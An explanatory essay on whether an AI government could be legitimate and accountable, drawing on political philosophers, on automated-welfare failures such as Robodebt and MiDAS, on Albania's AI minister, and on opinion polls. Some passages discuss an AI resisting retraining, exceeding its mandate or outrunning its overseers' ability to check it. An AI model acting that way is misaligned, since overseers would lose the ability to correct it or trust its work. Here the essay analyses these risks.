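When a government fines or imprisons someone, that person can ask what gives it the right, and "our policy is correct" doesn't obviously answer the question. Legitimacy is the moral standing that permits a government to rule. Accountability is its duty to explain its decisions to the people they affect, who can punish or remove it. Critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they mostly do so without engaging with the political philosophers who study it.

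Pure instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson think a government is legitimate if its results are good enough, while pure proceduralists judge it only by how it reaches its decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher prefers a mixed view, because pure instrumentalism would allow a court to treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and pure proceduralism would accept a respectful process that predictably led to disaster. On a mixed view, an AI's excellent results would count heavily in its favour but would not settle whether it may rule.

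### What makes the expert the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that they should therefore be in charge. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy".

Estlund holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. Qualified points of view exclude crazy and vicious ones but include many that are merely wrong. Even if one religion were true, its truth wouldn't entitle its priests to rule everyone else, because many decent and sensible people don't believe it. Estlund thinks claims to political expertise fail in the same way. Whatever qualifications someone proposes, reasonable people can doubt that they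 are the right ones, or suspect that those who have them share some bias.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the appeal to general acceptability was close to circular. He has a point, because someone has to decide which views are qualified, and the argument is circular if those turn out to be the views that favour democracy.

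An AI might also overcome some of the suspicion that human experts face. If its public forecasts had beaten everyone else's for thirty years, few reasonable people would doubt its skill at forecasting. But *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. For example, when a city has to decide whose losses matter more, the AI has no track record.

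Estlund's later work gives defenders of AI government more help than his famous question suggests. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares rule by the wise to parents overruling small children. Adults generally have a right to make their own mistakes, but small children don't, because their parents are so much better than they are at some decisions. Could a large enough gap in competence also justify overruling an electorate? Voters may even have less right to their mistakes than people who eat badly, because bad voters help to impose the result on others, while bad eaters mostly harm themselves. Estlund doesn't conclude that the wise should rule, but he insists that democrats must answer this argument.

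As in Brennan's argument about juries, an AI's greater competence could justify replacing voters only if the voters fell below some minimum standard. A superintelligent AI would be far more competent than voters, but its existence would not make them less competent.

*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority has to make up for some failing in the people who obey, so it is justified only if obeying doesn't leave them with much the same problem. Voters who know too little to choose a tax policy may also know too little to choose an AI to set it. A defender of AI government can reply that choosing an expert is often easier than doing the expert's work. People who couldn't remove an appendix can still choose a decent hospital, because they can find out how its patients fared.

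Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that judging a ruler by its results stops working when the ruler is far enough ahead of everyone else. The AI's policies would change so much that people couldn't easily tell how the country would have done without it, and it could influence the measures they judged it by. They would still notice a famine, but they would find it much harder to tell whether they had lost something that nobody measured during a prosperous decade.

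### The kind master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed that the AI was wise and good. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts from the Roman slave. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked all day, but only because the master let him, and Pettit calls this domination. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. Pettit thinks that her permission to speak falls short of freedom.

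Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. An agent dominates people if it has, and knows it has, the power to interfere more or less at will in their basic liberties. An AI ruler could meet both conditions, and so dominate people, whether or not it was conscious.

This objection doesn't apply to every powerful AI. Pettit distinguishes between an agent that can interfere with you and the possibility that such an agent might one day exist. An AI that advises the interior ministry doesn't dominate anyone just because a future government might put it in command of the police. If it already commanded the police and nobody could check it, it would dominate people even if it would never misuse that power.

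States have police too, and Pettit doesn't want to abolish states. He wants citizens to make sure that the state can't lock them in, single out particular people or impose whatever laws it likes. An AI state could let people emigrate, but this would help little if the same AI governed every country. It might also be very good at treating similar cases alike, since it has no relatives to favour. But Pettit wants independent courts to enforce equal treatment, so it wouldn't be enough for the AI to treat people equally by choice. The limit on what laws it can impose is the hardest condition for an AI ruler to meet. It requires elections and ways to challenge decisions, and these control a ruler only if it has to accept the outcome.

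Pettit imagines a family who learn that the state will build a prison behind their house. In a well-controlled state, they should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck and not necessarily a sign that the authorities were hostile to them. An AI government might bear them no spite, but if nobody controlled it, they would have to take that on trust.

One objection to Pettit is that if the people together can control the state, they become a new master over each individual. He replies that a people acting through elections and courts is more like a team with a few set plans. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, but they have no plan for attacking cyclists together. This suggests that AI would be less threatening if it had a short list of permitted actions and no means of doing anything else, like a system that adjusts traffic lights to reduce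 queues. But the case for AI rule depends on the AI finding new plans for new problems, so an AI with a list short enough to prevent domination could not govern.

Rost thinks that when an AI is radically more capable than its overseers, the gap in capability is itself the source of domination, so reforming institutions won't end the domination. This claim is too strong, because a prisoner doesn't dominate her guards by being cleverer than they are. It is more convincing when the AI holds office. Parliament might have a legal power to overrule the AI, but that power would do little good if no member could tell when to use it.

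### Is anyone above you?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that having a master is objectionable because it means standing below another person. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) uses this idea to explain much of political thought, including the case for democracy and the objection to paternalism. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be our superiors in this sense, and that it is a "category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state.

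Kolodny's objection may therefore not apply to AI. If the AI is only a complicated instrument, it has no rank, so nobody is beneath it. AI rule could be the most egalitarian government in history, because no king or president would be above anyone and every human would be equally subject to the same machine.

Estlund's idea of equality has a similar loophole. He says that people in a democracy are still subject to others, but symmetrically, so that no one has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return. If an AI that wasn't a person held all the power, no person would have legal power over any other, and AI rule would meet this condition. Estlund allows that democracy may require more, and AI rule is a good reason to think it does.

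Kolodny's account of democracy doesn't rule out AI government either. It requires that everyone have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence how power is used, and people are equal in this respect if none of them has any influence. Pettit points out that Kolodny isn't sure equal influence is necessary. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, questions whether Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive, and suggests that egalitarians should be open to other ways of reducing the threat of hierarchy. Sharp isn't proposing AI rule, but a defender of it could argue that it is one of those ways.

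The objection applies again if people control the AI. Kolodny says that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people. If a few people decide what the AI does, they stand above everyone else, however impersonal its decisions look.

The objection to hierarchy also returns if the AI is a person. Kolodny's restriction to natural persons would still exclude it, but that seems an odd place to draw the line. If an artificial person ruled for life while everyone courted its favour and feared its displeasure, its subjects would have much the same complaint as the subjects of a king. Comparing the exclusion of AIs with racism requires that AIs matter as we do, but the more like us they are, the more their rule looks like a hierarchy with humans at the bottom.

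### Decisions that nobody can follow

By "algocracy" Danaher doesn't mean robots seizing power. He means a system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

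Danaher fears that a series of useful improvements could make public decision-making resemble some of Amazon's warehouses. Software there puts each new item wherever there is a free shelf, so very different products sit side by side. This saves space and time, but workers need the software to find anything. He thinks taxpayers should be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses to identify tax cheats, even if they know it is good at catching them.

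Danaher also concedes that algorithms could catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss, and that carefully built ones might be less biased than the officials. He therefore weighs the loss of understanding against these benefits and doesn't treat it as decisive. That loss may well be acceptable when an algorithm chooses whom to audit, provided that a person then has to show that the taxpayer owes money. It would be much harder to defend when an algorithm chooses whom to imprison.

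Rost says people might not understand a decision either because the reasoning behind it is secret or because they can't follow it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure would largely have solved that problem. But people might be unable to follow a superintelligent AI's reasoning even if it showed them every step. Rost thinks only this second problem is inherent in rule by a superintelligent AI.

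Even then, people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. A trial can show whether a vaccine designed by an AI works. There is no test as good for an AI's decision to start a war, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Legislators could require the AI to give only reasons that people can follow, but Rost thinks it would then lose its advantage. It would lose some of that advantage, but a country might gladly accept the loss in its criminal courts while letting its weather service use any system that forecasts well.

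Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the way that human rulers do, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy have less force against them and that critics need new arguments. Even if this is true of the algorithm, the government that installs it still has duties to the public.

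### Who answers for a bad decision?

Suppose a health ministry wrongly stops paying for a drug, and patients die. To hold someone accountable, the families need somebody who answers for the decision, reasons that others can check, a sanction that matters to whoever decided, and a way to remove them. Some of these are much harder for an AI to provide than others. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses how AI can make it harder to question public decisions and hold anyone accountable for them.

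| What the families need | Human minister | AI minister whom humans can overrule | AI with final power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who answers | The minister, in parliament | The AI explains, and a named person takes responsibility | The AI explains, but answers to nobody |
| Reasons others can check | Partly | Partly, depending on the subject | Only as far as the AI allows |
| A sanction that matters | Disgrace, dismissal or prison | For the people responsible; doubtful for the AI | None |
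| A way to remove the decider | Dismissal or an election | Switching it off or replacing it | Only if it agrees |

An AI would be better than any minister at explaining decisions. It could talk to each affected family for as long as they liked and never lose its temper. But its explanation might not describe how it reached the decision. Answering for a decision also means accepting the consequences, and it isn't clear what those would be for an AI.

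A court can't jail an AI, or fine one that owns nothing. Engineers could switch it off or retrain it, but this would punish it only if it minded, and then it would have a motive to stop them. Retraining might still prevent the same mistake better than sacking a minister does, since the next minister may repeat it. But the families of those harmed wouldn't see anyone punished.

Removal is the easiest part of accountability to achieve with an AI, at least while humans control the computers. A ministry could replace a model overnight, whereas a disgraced minister can resist removal for months. The ministry would still need to know when to replace the model and have another system or a person ready to take over.

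In human institutions, one part of accountability can make up for another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor and check whether inflation is on target, and governments can appoint someone else. Rost argues that with a superintelligent AI the parts would fail together, because they all depend on overseers who can judge the AI's work.

After the deaths, everyone involved might have an excuse. The official says she couldn't have been expected to overrule a system with such a good record. The ministry says parliament told it to use the AI. The company that trained the AI says nobody could have foreseen this error. All three might be right, in which case no one is to blame.

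A legislature could still make the company pay even if it was not at fault, as many countries do with defective products. Pettit points out that people can have a fair complaint against whoever can put things right, even if nobody did anything wrong. Making the company liable would get the families some money and give the company a reason to be careful. But the company would answer to courts and shareholders, not to voters as a minister does. Legislators could instead make one official responsible for everything the AI decides, but if she had to sign ten thousand decisions a day, she couldn't review them properly and would mainly be there to take the blame.

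Making the AI a legal person could make it even easier for people to avoid responsibility. A company, for example, is a legal person, and when it goes bankrupt, its victims usually can't claim against its shareholders. Similarly, if the AI minister were a legal person with a small insurance fund, its makers could tell the families to sue the AI.

But legislators could make an AI a legal person and still hold its makers liable, just as courts sometimes hold directors liable for what their companies do. Some rights, such as legal protection from torment if an AI could suffer, also wouldn't excuse anyone from responsibility.

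### Rule by the people who own the AI

An AI government would run on somebody's computers, and somebody would be able to change its goals. Danaher considers the view that the real threat comes from the people who design such systems. He replies that even the designers may not fully understand them, and that if they do, rule by a small group of programmers is no more reassuring.

*AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the example of Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train its model's values. Anthropic can change it at any time without the agreement of anyone outside the company. That may be acceptable for a product that customers can stop using, but it would be a strange way to amend a country's constitution.

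The essay's other example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI acknowledged that the chatbot had aligned itself with what Musk might have said on a topic. The essay concludes that Grok was working exactly as intended, but this evidence doesn't establish intent. Still, people governed by such a system would have little reason to care whether its owner had intended it to follow his views. If Grok were deciding how to tax rocket launches, Musk's opinions could become law without him giving an order.

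Asking the public for its views doesn't necessarily change who is in charge. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, describes how Anthropic and a non-profit asked roughly a thousand Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. The company decided whether and how to use their answers. Amodei has suggested representative governments could have some input too, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow.

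Lovely was responding to Amodei, who had denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and said that legitimate democratic processes need to govern it. Amodei had also told CBS that he was open to oversight or "joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, though he thought it would take years. Lovely infers that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position, but Amodei's words don't establish that. Lovely is right, however, that companies have asked people how to adjust the technology and not whether to build it.

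Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of professing respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Torres also quotes Sam Altman as saying that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me". The companies can reply that nobody voted on the car or the smartphone, and that parliaments are free to regulate AI. That is a fair defence of an ordinary product, but a poor one for executives who think their product might kill everyone. If a factory owner believed his plant might poison the town, the residents wouldn't let him decide whether the risk was worth taking.

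O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence helps to concentrate power, because it casts AI companies as reluctant guardians who need huge investment, little regulation and control over the big decisions. The warnings could be true and still be useful to these companies. But one of O'Sullivan's own examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, fits the theory badly. It put its heaviest obligations on the makers of the largest models, so the warnings have sometimes brought these companies more regulation.

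Designers could try to prevent an AI's owners from ruling through it by building it to ignore their instructions. But if it took instructions from no one else, nobody could correct it. The alternative is an AI that obeys elected institutions, in which case humans still govern. The company that built it would be a contractor, like a shipyard that builds warships but doesn't command the navy.

### Could people vote for AI rule?

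Estlund says his question to the expert sometimes has a satisfactory answer. An elected president can say, "You elected me." Perhaps an AI could say something similar after a referendum.

In November 1852, about 97% of those who voted in France approved a new empire under Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte. He had already exiled opponents and censored the press, so the figure doesn't mean much. Even a fair vote would have given the French no regular way to dismiss him later. He ruled until 1870, when he lost a war with Prussia.

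A fair referendum would give an AI ruler a far stronger claim to legitimacy than a company's decision to install it, but voters might not know what they were agreeing to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) bases legitimacy on informed consent. It argues that replacing voting with an AI that summarised everyone's political preferences would leave people without the understanding or the equal share of control that democracy requires. Voters in a referendum on AI rule would be agreeing to policies that nobody had thought of yet. Elected politicians also adopt policies their voters didn't expect, but they have to stand for re-election.

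Children born after the referendum wouldn't have agreed to its result. This is true of every constitution, and nobody now alive voted to ratify the American one. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. Americans didn't adopt his plan, but they have amended their constitution twenty-seven times. One generation can set rules that last until a later one changes them, but a majority of today's voters has no right to take away later generations' chance to change the rules by installing an AI that nobody could remove.

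A defender might argue that authority doesn't require actual consent. Estlund himself has argued that people can sometimes be bound as if they had agreed, when refusing would be wrong. After a plane crash, for example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured, and he can't escape the duty by saying that he never accepted her authority. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that this idea can't establish political authority. Even if it could, it would bind people to whichever procedures solve the moral problem best, and these needn't be democratic. If only an AI government could end child poverty, Estlund's theory might bind people to accept it. He could reply that some of them might reasonably reject it, but that leads back to the dispute about whose views are qualified. The example also supports only temporary authority, since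 the flight attendant's ends when the ambulances arrive.

A reversible mandate is a much better answer to Estlund. Suppose voters choose an AI to govern for five years, an elected parliament can dismiss it on any day, and its mandate lapses unless voters renew it. What makes it boss is that the voters put it there and can remove it. They may have chosen it for its expertise, but its authority comes from their choice. Some citizens will think the choice is badly mistaken, as many do after every election, but they had an equal vote and will have another when the mandate expires.

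Voters could still lose control without voting to give it up. Rost describes how an AI with a limited job might acquire a larger one. Legislators pleased with its work give it more to do, or a crisis leads it to exceed its mandate and they approve this afterwards. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague enough for it to keep finding good reasons to cross them. After thirty years, parliament might still have the legal right to dismiss the AI, but perhaps nobody would remember how to run the hospitals without it.

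## What happened when governments automated decisions, and do people accept it?

Governments have used computers for years to decide who owes them money. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, this went so badly that courts and official investigators later examined the failures in detail. None of the systems was sophisticated, and the Australian one relied on little more than division. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what AI can do in 2026, but they are good evidence of who is held responsible when an automated decision is wrong.

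### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight and pays less to people who earned money in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry, says the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The tax office could supply only a person's income for the year, so the department divided it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one.

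Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (These figures are invented, and the real rules were more complicated.) She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to every payment. Averaging gives a different answer:

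Average income: 13 × A$2,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Apparent entitlement: A$550 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$100 a fortnight

Apparent debt: 13 × (A$550 − A$100) = A$5,850

The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually don't.

The woman could clear herself with payslips, if she still had them years later. One critic told the Law Society Journal that this moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress. The department was supposed to mark vulnerable people's files so that they got more help, but the markers often lapsed.

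A Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging probably wasn't lawful. The press was attacking the scheme by the end of 2016, and tribunal members rejected averaging in case after case. The government acted only when a recipient, Deanna Amato, sued it in the Federal Court. It conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero.

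In 2023 the Royal Commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but could penalise only those who still worked in the public service. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, which came from taxpayers, including the victims.

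### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The cruellest part of the Dutch childcare benefit system was a rule that could be applied without a computer. The state reimbursed most of what parents paid for childcare. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A mother who had received €12,000 and was €300 short on her contribution might have to repay all of it.

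From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past claims to give each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those that scored highest. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they began each review with a suspicion whose basis they couldn't examine. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

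The lawyer Eva González Pérez, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament persisted until they exposed what was happening. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, when the usual estimate was about 26,000 affected parents. The government has since recognised more than 40,000. The inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it for years.

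The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the government's treatment of benefit claimants, which is a rare reason for a government to fall. The resignation was an incomplete form of accountability, because the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. When a worker's account of her earnings or her reason for leaving a job didn't match her employer's, the software sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times their value, and take the money from her wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also sometimes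 spread earnings evenly over a period, a mistake Australia later made on a larger scale.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Putting a person in the process seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But an official who wrongly labels people as fraudsters 44% of the time is a poor safeguard, and anyone who proposes "a human in the loop" as the answer to automated government should explain why their version would work better.

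Claimants, legal clinics and reporters exposed the errors, and the state's auditor then criticised the agency. Michigan refunded money it had wrongly collected. Some claimants also sued for damages in 2015, but only in 2022 did the state's supreme court rule that they could seek them. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million.

### Were these failures of computers or of people?

A defender of AI government can reasonably say that people caused most of this. People chose the averaging formula, wrote the all-or-nothing rule and ignored the lawyers. A current AI model reviewing the woman's file would probably detect that her wages stopped in the middle of the year, and it could read ten thousand payslips without fatigue.

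This is a good answer to anyone who cites Robodebt as proof that machines can't judge a benefit claim, but it is less helpful as an argument for giving machines power. The Australian department carried on despite accurate advice, so it might have ignored a cleverer adviser too. An AI that nobody could ignore would avoid this problem, but it would need somebody to correct it when it misread the law. Robodebt's victims had help from tribunals, a court, newspapers and opposition politicians, none of whom answered to the department, and they still waited about four years.

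Automation did make the harm spread faster. Officials had been checking around 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, and at its height Robodebt produced about that many letters in a week. When a clerk applies a bad formula slowly, complaints may expose the mistake before it has ruined many people's lives.

### Where algorithms have done better

The best-known evidence for algorithms in public decisions comes from bail. In New York City, judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the main legal question is whether she will come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013 and compared its choices with the judges'. The model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without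 more missed dates.

The judges' mistakes were sometimes large. They released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by comparing judges, since some are much more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less by chance. Lenient judges release some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, which shows how such defendants behave when free. The 24.7% is still a simulated figure, because no court ever handed its decisions to the model.

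Results from real courtrooms are less impressive. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) found that seeing the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. That score was a simple points system, though, much cruder than the New York model. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023) found that when judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

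So the answer depends on the algorithm and the judge. The Angelova result suggests letting a few good judges overrule the software and discouraging the rest from doing so, though it's hard to imagine judges agreeing on who belongs in which group.

Algorithms may be better suited to decisions in which most people want the same thing. Governments often send refugees to whichever town has room. Kirk Bansak and colleagues (2018) used American and Swiss records to predict where each refugee was most likely to find work, and estimated that matching people to places this way would raise employment by roughly 40 to 70%. This was also a test on past data. But few people seem likely to object to helping refugees find work, whereas bail requires someone to decide how many missed court dates justify keeping an extra person in jail.

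### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started as a chatbot that January. Rama said it would oversee public procurement and, according to the Tirana Times, promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

The president's decrees were more modest. They made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", as JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) explains. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions, arguing that the president had invented a kind of ministry the constitution doesn't mention.

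The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that, according to the ruling, using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. The full reasons followed in November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of Diella as a program without legal capacity that the state uses to process procurement data. The rules on who may become a minister therefore don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

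The opposition lost its case largely because the court didn't accept that there was any minister to remove. Diella has no legal power to decide anything, which makes the title of minister rather silly. If a tender goes wrong, Rama is to blame, and that is a better answer about who is responsible than Robodebt's victims got for several years.

It is too early to say whether Diella has reduced corruption. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The article also reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The allegations haven't been proved, and Diella's own development wasn't among the tenders in question.

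But the case shows the problem with the idea of an AI minister that can't be bribed. People can still bribe whoever writes the tender's requirements, enters the data or maintains the software. Rama seems undeterred. *Pas "Diellës", krijohet "Gjoni"* (2026) reports that on 17 November he announced a second AI, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside the first.

The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a "National AI System" would join its cabinet from January 2026, but only as an advisory member. In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. He promised to take his policies from voters' conversations with a chatbot, but he would have held the seat himself.

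### What people tell pollsters

In January 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they supported reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were opposed. These answers may not show that people are ready for AI rule, though they are still cited as evidence of it. The survey took place nearly two years before ChatGPT, when hardly any respondents had talked to a capable AI, and Spaniards who said yes may have been expressing dissatisfaction with their politicians.

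A much more relevant poll came out in November 2026. Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives these results:

| What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
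| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| A world without work | 65% oppose it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

The question about living as AI's pets came from the same poll. According to Koenfucius, it compared people to "pet dogs", and two thirds of respondents rejected that life. He also reports that six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm, so fear of a wicked AI can't be people's only objection.

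With 2,000 respondents, chance would usually move these figures by only two or three points, but the wording of the question could move them much further. Few adults like being compared to a dog, so some of the two thirds may have been rejecting the comparison as much as the life it described. A question about free time, good hospitals and no tax forms might have won much more support, even if it described the same arrangement. That question would also be loaded, because it leaves out the loss of control.

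Another poll shows how much the choice of question can matter. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Two months later, a majority in the Blue Rose poll said they would push the button. Opinion may have hardened over the autumn, but it seems likelier that people are more willing to say they would push a button than to support a policy.

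Most other recent polls measure worry about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A person could hold all these opinions and still accept a well-tested AI running the pensions office.

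Many people do accept AI for administrative work. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2025, about 70% said AI should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefit claims. We don't know how many of them had heard of MiDAS, which was used for this purpose.

### Experiments on legitimacy

Polls about distant futures can't easily separate dislike of AI from dislike of losing control. So some researchers have described the same public decision to different groups of people, changing only who or what makes it, and asked how legitimate the decision seems.

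Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to rate a way of dividing the European Union's budget. Some read that EU politicians would decide, some that an AI would decide alone, and others that politicians and an AI would decide together. Participants rated how much say citizens had, how good the process was and how good they expected the results to be. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and results of the mixed arrangement about as highly as those of politicians alone. They tended to consider it illegitimate for an AI to decide alone.

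Surprisingly, participants didn't expect good results from AI either. If they had thought AI made better decisions but had no right to make them, they would have given it low marks for citizens' say and high marks for results. Their low expectations were sensible in 2020 but may not last as AI improves. If people come to expect better budgets from an AI, a new version of the experiment could show whether they would accept its rule or still want a politician to sign the budgets.

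Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) asked British participants how much weight different parties should have in public decisions. The participants gave AI some weight, but considerably less than politicians, human experts or ordinary citizens. This fits the German result and the way governments have used AI so far, as an adviser with a human formally responsible for the decision.

An obvious weakness of these studies is that participants read about a decision on a screen, and nothing happened to them afterwards. Someone whose benefit is stopped may care a great deal about who stopped it, or may not care at all as long as it is restored quickly.

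### Does it matter what people think?

Political scientists use "perceived legitimacy" for people's belief that a government has the right to rule. A government can have perceived legitimacy without having that right, as when subjects revered appalling kings. Majorities have also been badly wrong about whom to exclude. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. The 72% opposition to legal rights for AI is therefore very weak evidence about whether an AI that could suffer would deserve them.

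Public opinion matters more when the question is who may govern, because on many theories a government's authority depends partly on whether the people it governs accept it. On those theories, the fact that 59% reject a world run by superintelligent AI counts directly against creating one. A pure instrumentalist will see their opposition as a practical problem, because people who resent their government evade its taxes and sabotage its plans. She could also hope that they will change their minds once services such as hospitals improve.

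People might come to approve of an AI ruler after the handover, but that would be weaker evidence than approval given beforehand, because by then the ruler would control much of what people know and could have influenced them to approve. It would also come too late for anyone who still wanted to refuse.

A poll can't supply consent in advance either. The respondents had a few minutes, no chance to question anyone and no reason to think their answers would bind them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a more demanding process. It would begin with a worldwide consultation through chatbots and go on to citizens' assemblies, where people hear arguments and answer each other. She concedes that a document based on a huge but unrepresentative group would have "limited legitimacy". Anthropic, for example, used an AI interviewer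 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. That is about forty times as many people as Blue Rose sampled, but Claude users are unlikely to represent everyone else.

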